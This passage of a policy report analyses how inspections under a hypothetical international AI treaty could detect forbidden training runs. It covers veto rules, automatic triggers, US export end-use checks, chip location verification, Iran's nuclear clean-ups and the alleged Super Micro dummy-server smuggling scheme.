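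A suspected government can also use its veto to block an inspection without violating the agreement, whereas refusing entry after the Council has called for one would be a violation. The Council decides whether a violation has occurred, apparently by the same consensus, so the government could block that finding too.

Negotiators could fix much of this by removing a member's vote on inspections in its own territory. With two members, the accuser would then decide alone, as under the INF Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union each demand inspections up to a yearly quota. The cap of 20 would act as the quota here. The change would not help when the suspect was an ally of the other member, because that member would still have a vote.

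Under Article III, the head of the technical body may lower the training limits or the permitted number of chips immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. However, this official cannot order an inspection. Letting the official start one unless a majority of a larger council objected would make it much harder for one government to block it.

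### Inspections that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for cases where no government is willing to accuse another. They would rely mainly on a monitoring network that combines data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use with voluntary company reports.

Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely. They would visit other facilities when a member state asked or when the network found something strange, such as a data center that had used 60% of its power supply for months suddenly using 95% for three weeks.

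A chip that appears to be in the wrong place could also prompt an inspection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a way to check a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the response time were impossible for the chip's declared location, officials could ask for a video tour or visit the site. A visit is more reliable because someone could stage the video or generate it with AI. The timing method works poorly before chips are installed, while they are in transit or in a warehouse.

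Automatic triggers would have the advantage of requiring no accusation or vote. The main difficulty is deciding how unusual activity must be to cause an alarm, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose a country has 300 declared data centers and the network checks each one every day. If one innocent reading in 1,000 causes an alarm, the country will have about 110 false alarms a year. Staying within the draft's cap of 20 would require the average site to cause no more than one false alarm every 15 years. A less sensitive alarm would achieve that, but it would miss more violations.

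The rule for the alarm would also cause problems. An operator who knew it could keep a forbidden job just below the trigger, but if only the inspectorate knew it, a suspected state could claim that someone had adjusted it to target one of its sites. The inspectorate could reduce this suspicion by locking away a copy of the rule before monitoring began and showing it to the suspected state afterwards, but would then need a new rule.

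Triggers would also do little to find a hidden site like the paper mill, because it would not send reports. An alarm showing that 10,000 chips had stopped responding from their declared address would be very useful, but the inspectors would have to go to that address, and the chips would be somewhere else.

### How much would access achieve?

Researchers disagree about how much inspections could contribute. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspecting whole laboratories could reliably enforce even detailed limits on AI development. In its view, China would have a strong incentive to accept mutual audits in a sufficiently dangerous period if the United States slowed its own development first. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden clusters as only a supplement to other methods.

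These positions conflict less than they seem to. Auditors can learn a great deal at a known laboratory by questioning researchers and comparing their work with the computing records, but they can't audit an undeclared one. A state could show inspectors a compliant company in Shanghai or San Francisco while a smaller team worked elsewhere. The audit might still provide a clue, such as the unexplained departure of several senior researchers, but someone would have to use it to find the other site.

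Wasil and colleagues take a middle position. Inspectors would estimate computing power at data centers and check whether the sites follow hardware rules. They could also count chips at factories and, at AI companies, interview staff, read documents and perhaps review code. All these visits would need the host state's permission. Wasil and colleagues expect every method to have weaknesses, so they would combine several with different weaknesses. They also think inspectors at a data center could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips there kept activity logs.

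Scher and colleagues nevertheless call challenge inspections "critical", because governments that see no credible threat of detection may fear that their rivals will cheat. The credibility of that threat depends on more than how fast inspectors get in. Suppose somebody reports a hidden site in half of all cases, the Council approves 90% of the resulting requests, and inspectors arrive in time to find evidence in 80% of the inspections. A cheating state then has a 36% chance of exposure. If it can veto nine out of ten requests, that chance falls to 4%. Faster entry could improve only the 80% figure, and raising it to 100% would increase the chance of exposure from 4% to just 5%.

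More access also has drawbacks for honest states. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that every increase in assurance may reveal valuable secrets. Limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more access. The article considers a milder bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, with no cap on the size of the runs. States would have less reason to hide their runs, since they could carry out almost any run they were willing to declare. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from a secret lead might refuse even these terms.

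The US and Chinese governments are far from such a bargain, since their new dialogue has no verification mechanisms, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Experts from the two countries have proposed red lines around nuclear systems and a hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

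Some joint work on verification has begun outside government. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that others can check. They consider three approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing, with help from officials and industry.

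## What access to AI chips and data centers do governments have today?

No government has a general right to enter an AI data center in another country. The closest practice is the American end-use check, in which US officials visit foreign buyers of controlled goods such as AI chips. They made 1,840 of these visits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. They need the host government's cooperation, and they start from an address on a shipping document. If they find that chips are missing from that address, somebody else has to trace them.

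### How officials arrange a check

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the programme. Its officers make a *pre-license check* before the Bureau decides on an export licence and a *post-shipment verification* after the goods have left. According to the Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, only 54 of the 1,840 checks came before a licensing decision. The other 97% were attempts to confirm what had happened to goods already abroad.

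The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how the US checks on exported goods. Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deals. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer agrees a date with them through the US embassy. The officer then goes to where the goods should be, asks to see them and collects evidence such as invoices and photographs. The check is rated *favourable* if the buyer is using the goods as promised, *unfavourable* if there are signs of a violation, and *unverified* if the officer can't complete it, for example because nobody will let them in.

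American law gives these officers no power to force their way into a foreign building. In China, the Ministry of Commerce must approve and schedule each visit, under an understanding the two governments reached in an exchange of letters in April 2004. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, when a licence application covers controlled goods worth more than $50,000, the Chinese importer generally also has to obtain a statement from the ministry about who will use them. This arrangement is reasonable if the ministry wants to stop private smugglers, but if the buyer works for the Chinese government, that government learns about the inspection in advance.

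### Eleven officers and the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officer posts in nine cities.

| Post | Officers | Places whose trade rules the post explains |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Frankfurt | 2 | European Union, Switzerland |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei | 1 | None listed separately |
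| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Helsinki | 1 | None listed separately |

The officers carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, averaging nearly 150 each, or about three a week. Two agents based in the United States travel to countries that no officer covers. The officers and agents all check many goods besides AI chips, including machine tools and aircraft parts.

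Coverage is thinnest in the region where it matters most for AI. One officer covers all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, which calls the region central to AI-chip smuggling. Even if that officer did nothing but inspect servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, most would arrive uninspected.

The number of officers may have grown since the Bureau published its list. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that the Bureau, which he heads, had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He may have counted other staff, or posts that Congress had recently funded but the Bureau had not yet filled. He also asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, because his staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". These increases would help,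 but 65 officers would still be few for the world's trade in controlled goods.

The auditors calculated that the Bureau checks less than 1% of the items exported each year. The Bureau objected, with some justification, that most American exports are harmless or outside its jurisdiction, so the figure is a poor measure of how often it checks the risky ones. The share of exported AI servers that an officer has seen would be a better measure, but no such figure appears to be public.

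### Sixty days, and then sixty more

Until October 2022, China could refuse end-use checks with few consequences. Its government had not allowed one for more than two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a policy that punishes a company when its government prevents a check. The law firm Akin Gump explains the terms in its alert *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

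If the host government's lack of cooperation prevents officials from completing a check within 60 days of requesting it, the Bureau starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the check still hasn't been done 60 days after the listing, the Bureau starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, must decide whether to make that second move. A company could still go from no listing to the Entity List in a little over four months without having done anything wrong.

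The Unverified List is mostly a nuisance. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions for a company on it, and they must get a signed statement from the company before sending it goods that need no licence. The company must promise in the statement to cooperate with checks on any controlled item it has handled in the past five years. The Entity List is much more serious. Its entries specify which goods need a licence, often everything that US export rules cover, and the government may well refuse the licence.

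The policy worked quickly in China. In December 2022 Alan Estevez, who then led the Bureau, described a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). American officials completed more than 90 checks there in about seven months and more than 130 in the first year. The Bureau took 26 Chinese companies off the Unverified List that December, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*.

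Russia did not give in, and the Bureau put nine Russian organisations on the Entity List at the same time because nobody had been able to check them for 60 days or more. The threat of losing American trade carried less weight in Russia than in China, where companies had a lot of it to lose, because the United States was already refusing to license most sensitive exports to Russia. Such a threat would also mean little to a secret data center full of smuggled or domestically made chips, which has no legal supplies to cut off.

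At the speed assumed for the paper mill, 10,000 H100s would do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, twice the invented treaty's limit. After another 60 days, when the government would only be starting to discuss the Entity List, they would have done four times the limit.

It is not entirely clear how firmly the policy still applies. In August 2026, the Unverified List regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, still allowed companies to be listed because of obstruction by their host government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025), which added 18 companies in six countries, included the same ground among its general reasons. The 60-day deadlines, however, come from a separate memorandum. It is not known to have been repealed, but no recent case confirms that officials are keeping to the deadlines. The news site Legis1 reported that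 members of Congress complained in July 2026 about a "stalled entity list". If Chinese officials believe that nobody is adding companies, the threat that restored access in 2022 is now much weaker.

### What the checks have caught

An American export control officer's check in Singapore gave one of the earliest warnings in a recent AI-chip case. In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two people who ran a small company, ALX Solutions, with sending Nvidia chips to China without licences. According to their court filing, a 2023 invoice for $28.4 million named a buyer in Singapore. The officer couldn't confirm that the chips had arrived, and found no such company at the address. The arrests came about two years after the invoice.

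Checks were much less effective in the largest case so far. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. They allege that the scheme used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply about $25,000 of computers and networking per H100-equivalent, so $2.5 billion would pay for very roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

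Two other cases are smaller. In the testimony *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the Commerce official in charge of enforcement, cited both as recent successes. He credited work with the Justice Department and did not mention end-use checks. In Texas, prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In Florida, prosecutors said four people had sent 400 older A100 chips to China and that investigators had stopped two further shipments.

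| Where prosecutors brought charges | Goods they described | Shipments began | Charges became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | H100s and other chips | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Florida | 400 A100s, plus two blocked shipments | October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | October 2024 | December 2025 | 14 months |
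| New York | $2.5 billion of servers | 2024 | March 2026 | 15 to 26 months |

Officials knew about the schemes sooner than these gaps suggest. Investigators often know about a scheme for months while they collect enough evidence for a trial, and in Florida they must have known before they blocked the last two shipments. An inspectorate that needed only a credible suspicion could act sooner. Even so, all of these timetables are far longer than the 21 days in the hypothetical case. In thirteen months, the paper mill could have completed a dozen forbidden runs.

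These are also only the cases officials found. At the same rough price, the goods in all four cases amount to about a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and nearly all of that comes from the New York case. If that Super Micro scheme had stayed secret, the problem would look much smaller from public records.

Success rates for checks in general look better than this, but they measure something else. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks that mainly concerned goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The auditors reviewed 157 of these checks, including every unfavourable and unverified one. The Bureau pointed out that nearly 20% of the 676 checks were unfavourable or unverified, and took this as a sign that the checks work. That is partly fair, because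 specialists choose suspicious deals to check and about a fifth of those deals deserved the suspicion. But officers failed to get an answer more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation. A favourable rating can also be wrong if the company deceives the officers.

Follow-up after a bad result is weaker. Only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to a place on the Unverified List, and specialists admitted they should have nominated the companies in 19 others. In one of those 19, an officer found that the buyer had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be, and recommended a listing, but nobody acted on the recommendation. The Bureau is also supposed to put companies with unverified checks on an internal watch list within days, but it left 15 of them off altogether, and one company waited 706 days. The auditors blamed weak supervision, and the Bureau blamed its workload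 after the invasion of Ukraine.

Some delay starts even earlier, because specialists may look for old deals. One looked for deals up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. After five years, a machine tool is probably still in the same factory, but an AI chip may have changed hands several times and been used in dozens of training runs. An AI inspectorate could use much of the American procedure, but it would need to check shipments soon after they were made and act on a failed visit the same week.

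### Asking a chip where it is

A chip that reported its own location would save officers a lot of travel. In the timing check that IAPS describes, the trusted server could send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits its distance:

*greatest distance* = *signal speed* × *round-trip time* ÷ 2

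Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the buyer says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. A signal could travel there and back in as little as 3 milliseconds. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives in 10, the chip is not in Shenzhen.

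A reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick one is good evidence that a chip is near the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network or a smuggler may have delayed it. The method would fail if someone copied the chip's secret key, since another machine in Kuala Lumpur could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. It also can't distinguish a declared data center from a basement in the next street.

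In practice, this is a way to notice that chips have left a country or stopped responding, so that an officer can visit their declared address immediately instead of a year later. It would have been very useful in the Super Micro case. It would not have helped with the paper mill if the host state made its own chips or kept its imported ones off the internet.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. The introduced version would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a location mechanism before export. Licence holders would also have to report credible signs that chips had been diverted or that someone had tampered with the mechanism. As of December 2026, the bill is not known to have become law. Like the reward bill for informants, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before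 then.

Companies and officials have begun tracking chips in limited ways. In December 2025 Nvidia described software that can show customers where their chips are, but customers choose whether to install it, and those who buy from smugglers presumably won't. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers. A tracker in the packaging can reveal a delivery route, but it can't show where the servers are once someone throws the packaging away.

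A legal requirement for tracking may also put off honest buyers. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. A treaty would ease this problem because the states would have agreed to the checks and could examine the mechanism together, whereas a buyer abroad now has to trust the country that imposed it.

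### Testing a model without entering a building

Governments have gained more access to AI models than to the data centers where companies train them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

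To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an API (an interface that lets outside programs send the model questions) or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission strong power even over developers in California or Hangzhou, if they want to sell in Europe.

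But the power applies to models that a company places on the European market. It does not include a right to enter a data center and count chips, and the Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. The secret model at the paper mill would fall outside the power on both grounds. Even an honest evaluation of a declared model would reveal little about the developer's computing. Testers could find that a model is good at chemistry, but they couldn't easily tell from its answers whether the developer had used 9 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and they couldn't tell at all whether the developer had a second, undeclared model.

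The United States has no equivalent law. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies volunteer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The bill is not known to have passed either chamber. It would let officials examine more than the European law does, potentially including the trained model itself, but it too depends on officials knowing who the developer is.

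To enter a suspicious building in the United States, an American inspector would need the owner's consent or a legal basis such as a search warrant. A judge can issue a warrant only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Owning 10,000 undeclared AI chips is not a crime in the United States, so an anonymous letter reporting them at a paper mill in Ohio might not be enough to get an inspector inside. A country with laws like these would have to change them before it could keep its promises under an AI agreement, let alone admit foreign inspectors within 24 hours.

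### Inspectors who never leave

Some AI companies have offered closer access than any of these laws requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, committed the company to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside the company instead of testing a finished model from elsewhere. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary, and their value will depend partly on whether the evaluators can read job records and talk to staff without a manager present.

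A permanent evaluator has two advantages over a visitor. The company gets no notice, because the evaluator is already there when somebody decides to break the rules. The evaluator also knows how the site normally runs. Suppose a company's 10,000-chip cluster usually runs about 40 jobs at once, and one Monday 6,000 of the chips are assigned to a single unnamed job. A visitor in May would not know this was unusual, but an evaluator who had watched the cluster since January would ask about it by midday, when the job had done perhaps 2 × 10²² FLOP.

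To see this, though, evaluators need access to the computing records, not just a desk at headquarters. AI companies rent many of their chips, so an evaluator in San Francisco may be thousands of kilometres from the data center that houses them. The company can show which jobs it started there, but only the data center's owner can show what the other chips were doing. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore not replace inspectors at the cloud companies.

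They would do even less about a site outside both. A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered, so its risk of being caught depends on the weakest part of the system. Suppose a forbidden run has a 30% chance of discovery at a declared data center and a 50% chance at a hidden one. The government would use the declared data center. If resident evaluators raised the chance there to 90%, it would switch to a hidden site, and its risk would rise from 30% to 50%. But if hidden sites had only a 20% chance of discovery, the government would have built one anyway, and putting evaluators in every declared data center in the country would leave its risk at 20%.

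Evaluators stationed in declared data centers can still make a hidden site more expensive. If nobody can borrow chips from a declared data center unnoticed, the government has to pay for a second site, which leaves more traces and involves more witnesses. But somebody still has to follow up those leads and send an inspector to the right address, which evaluators can't do from inside a known data center.

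## What can be hidden before inspectors enter?

Inspectors who reach the right address may still find nothing incriminating, because the people inside have usually had some warning. Operators can stop a forbidden job in seconds, but removing a substation takes weeks. The evidence that is hardest to remove is also the least useful for working out what the chips were doing. Nuclear inspectors have had evidence that was both hard to remove and revealing, such as the uranium they found in Iran at sites that workers had already cleaned.

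### What disappears first

Nobody appears to have timed a clean-up at an AI data center, so the times below are rough estimates for a site like the paper mill, with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers.

| Evidence | Time to remove | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs | Seconds to minutes | What the chips are doing now |
| Logs and saved copies of the model | Minutes to hours | Which jobs ran earlier, and how large they were |
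| Drives | Hours | The same, if the files are still on them |
| Servers with their chips | Days | How many chips the site held |
| Network cabling and cooling | Days to weeks | That many powerful computers worked there, perhaps as one cluster |
| Substation | Weeks to months | How much power the site could draw |
| Building | Months | Very little |

Even the 24 hours' notice in MIRI's draft would give an operator enough time to remove everything in the first three rows, which list nearly all the direct evidence of a forbidden training run.

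Operators can also copy a trained model to another site before destroying the evidence at the first. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second link would copy it to another city in about 11 minutes.

Removing the drives takes longer than deleting files. At eight drives per server, 20 people each pulling two drives a minute would need about four hours to remove all 10,000. Inspectors would then find the empty slots, which would be hard to explain innocently. Deleted logs would also leave a gap. If an agreement required operators to keep logs for a year, having no records from before the notice would itself be a violation. That rule would deter cheating more at a declared site than at the paper mill, where the operators are already violating the agreement and have little to lose from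 a further violation.

Most of the cabling, cooling and power equipment would still be there after a notice period of a few days, but ordinary data centers and bitcoin mines have much of the same equipment. Very fast links between all the servers are more suspicious, since they suggest that the chips worked on shared jobs. The building itself proves almost nothing, because it was a paper mill before it housed any chips. The heavy equipment is mainly useful for disproving a cover story. If the host state claims that the mill has stood empty for years, a new transformer weighing tens of tonnes is hard to explain.

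### What Iran cleaned, and what inspectors still found

Iran secretly tested centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. Three IAEA reports from 2003, all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describe the agency's dealings with the workshop. According to the June report, the IAEA asked in February to visit the workshop and take samples. Iran refused at first, arguing that it had to allow such visits only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not yet accepted. It admitted making centrifuge parts at the workshop but denied using any uranium there.

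Iran let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not let them take samples. According to the IAEA's November report, Iranian officials kept one building closed in March, saying it was a storeroom and that they had no keys.

Inspectors took samples between 9 and 12 August, more than five months after they had asked to. In its August report, the IAEA noted "considerable modification of the premises" since March, which Iran attributed to turning a storage facility into a laboratory. Walls had been removed and large areas freshly painted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. The IAEA warned that the changes might make the samples less accurate. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. Five weeks after the IAEA presented the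 results, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop.

Iran had also moved the centrifuges. In early October, Iranian officials said they had scrapped the machines, but they had stored them elsewhere in Tehran. Inspectors saw them at the end of the month.

At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, the IAEA was looking for something much larger. Member states had told it that in 2000 Iran had installed a big cylinder there, suitable for explosive tests relevant to nuclear weapons, and then built a building around it. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), the agency first asked for access in February 2012 and completed its visit and sampling on 20 September 2015, more than three and a half years later.

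Commercial satellite images of the site taken in the meantime appeared to show workers covering the main building, changing its outer walls and replacing part of the roof, while large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Workers also demolished five other buildings or structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

The IAEA's director-general found no cylinder. Iranian experts had taken the samples without inspectors present, The Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* reported, although the IAEA said it had made sure the samples were authentic. The laboratories found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be chemically processed. The IAEA considered two particles too few to show any link to the use of nuclear material. American officials reportedly thought the particles probably came from past weapons work, according to FDD's *Uranium Particles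 at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from a Washington think tank.

The samples were more useful for testing Iran's explanation. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratories did not find the compounds that long storage should have left. The clean-up might have washed those away too, which weakens this evidence. Still, the IAEA concluded that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account, and that the work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to check.

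The delay was much shorter at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, publicly described a warehouse there as a secret nuclear store on 27 September 2018. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), which calls the site only "location 1", says the agency had information about it that month. From early November, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. Inspectors took samples in February 2019, about five months after Netanyahu's speech, and found particles of processed natural uranium. Further analysis found low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium. The IAEA did not find Iran's explanations technically credible.

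The same IAEA report covers the two sites that Iran kept closed to inspectors for months in 2020. Most of the buildings at one had been demolished in 2004, and a clean-up had begun at the other in July 2019. Samples from both contained processed uranium.

Cleaning was more successful at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, which Iran stripped and levelled in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA later decided that another visit would have no value. But Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog by arms-control specialists, reports that inspectors had sampled vacuum equipment once stored at the site and found uranium enriched to 36% and 54%. Iran said the supplier had contaminated the equipment.

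### Why the uranium was still there

Uranium decays very slowly. Half of any amount of uranium-238, its most common form, remains after 4.5 billion years. It also spreads easily. When the uranium gas used in centrifuges leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny particles, which settle in cracks, ventilation ducts and soil.

A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, so one gram could form about 170 billion of them. A clean-up that removed 99.9999% of that gram would leave about 170,000 particles. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can analyse single particles from them.

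The mix of isotopes in even one uranium particle can show what people did to it. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. A particle with 36% uranium-235 must have come from an enrichment plant.

Enriched uranium that inspectors find may have been produced in another country. Iran blamed the highly enriched particles at Kalaye on imported centrifuge parts, but many people doubted this. In Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet*, from 2004, a diplomat argued that imported parts should have spread contamination evenly through Iran's nuclear sites, whereas inspectors had found it concentrated in a few. The Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* reported that the IAEA thought one room at Kalaye had held more than trace quantities. In 2005, however, the agency concluded that its findings, on balance, supported Iran's explanation for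 most of the highly enriched uranium. The particles exposed secret work at Kalaye but also made it look more advanced than it probably was.

### Does AI computing leave anything as lasting?

A finished training run probably leaves no physical evidence for inspectors to find. Training a model only moves electric charge around inside chips and warms the hall. Once the hall has cooled, no known physical test can show whether the chips trained a forbidden model or did other work, such as weather forecasting.

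The nearest equivalent to a uranium particle may be the usage counter on a storage drive. Many drives record how many hours they have run and how much data they have written, and the totals normally remain after someone deletes the files. If the host state said that the mill's servers arrived last week, but their drives had run for 800 hours, inspectors would know that the story was false. They would not know whether the work was forbidden, though. Unlike the dust in a building, the drives are also something the operators could have completely replaced during the notice period.

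The trained model is far better evidence than a counter, but it can be moved off the site. If the host state uses the model, outsiders may eventually notice what it can do and have reason to suspect a forbidden training run, but they wouldn't know which building it happened in.

This makes delay a bigger problem for AI inspectors than for nuclear inspectors. Iran had five months to remove whatever was in the Turquzabad warehouse, but inspectors could still prove that uranium had been there. After a five-month delay at the paper mill, inspectors might find only a clean hall with an unusually good power supply.

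### Dummy servers in a warehouse

Iran tried to disguise what it was doing at active sites. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe a different kind of concealment, an attempt to make missing goods appear to be present. The main official account is the Justice Department's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the indictment but does not name the manufacturer. News reports identify the manufacturer as Super Micro, which is not a defendant.

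According to the indictment, the buyer in South-East Asia claimed to be the final user, but a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and they went on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers, including in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. They later allegedly used some of the dummies to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and another broker unpacked them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing this.

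The indictment dates the staging to December 2025 and accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department calls the staging "an attempt to pass" the inspection and does not say whether the officer believed it.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His plea does not prove the case against the other two. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was still a fugitive in October. Liaw's trial was scheduled for 2 November. *Supermicro Smuggling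 Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that it had moved to March 2027, but no known court document confirms this.

Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was also investigating Super Micro and had received only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The company said it had been responsive.

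If the allegations are right, switching on almost any server in the warehouse would have exposed the scheme. A more careful smuggler would mix real servers with dummies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 boxes contain dummies. Inspectors who test 20 boxes at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one dummy, and those who test 60 have a 96% chance. They would have to choose the boxes themselves and bring enough power to run a server, which takes slightly longer than reading stickers.

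A chip that could sign messages, as in IAPS's location check, would identify itself, which a replica with a sticker could not do. Labels were also unreliable in a separate American case. Prosecutors said that Fanyue Gong had workers in New Jersey replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. An undercover agent watched the workers change the labels on 12 May 2025, so federal agents didn't need to rely on them when they seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

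### What would have defeated the concealment?

Inspectors have several ways to respond when a host hides evidence, but few would have worked in every case. The table gives a judgment for each case, assuming the allegations about the dummy servers are true.

| Response | Kalaye | Parchin | Turquzabad | Dummy servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit monitoring | Probably too late | Only if the cylinder was still there in 2012 | Only if it began before the goods left | Too late |
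| Satellite watch | No, the work was mostly indoors | Revealed the clean-up | Revealed the scraping | No |
| Records held elsewhere | Yes | Partly | None known | Probably, if the shipping records were honest |
| Serial numbers | No | No | No | Only if the chips reported them |
| Interviews | Partly | No | No | Possibly, with warehouse staff |

*Exit monitoring* can catch only what is still inside when it begins. Iran dismantled the test equipment at Kalaye at the end of 2002, before the IAEA asked to visit. At Parchin, removing the cylinder whole would probably have required opening the building, and satellite images showed work on the walls and roof after February 2012. This work is consistent with a late removal, but the IAEA never established when the cylinder left. Guards at the warehouse with the dummy servers should have watched the entrance instead of the exit, because thousands of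 replicas had to be brought in.

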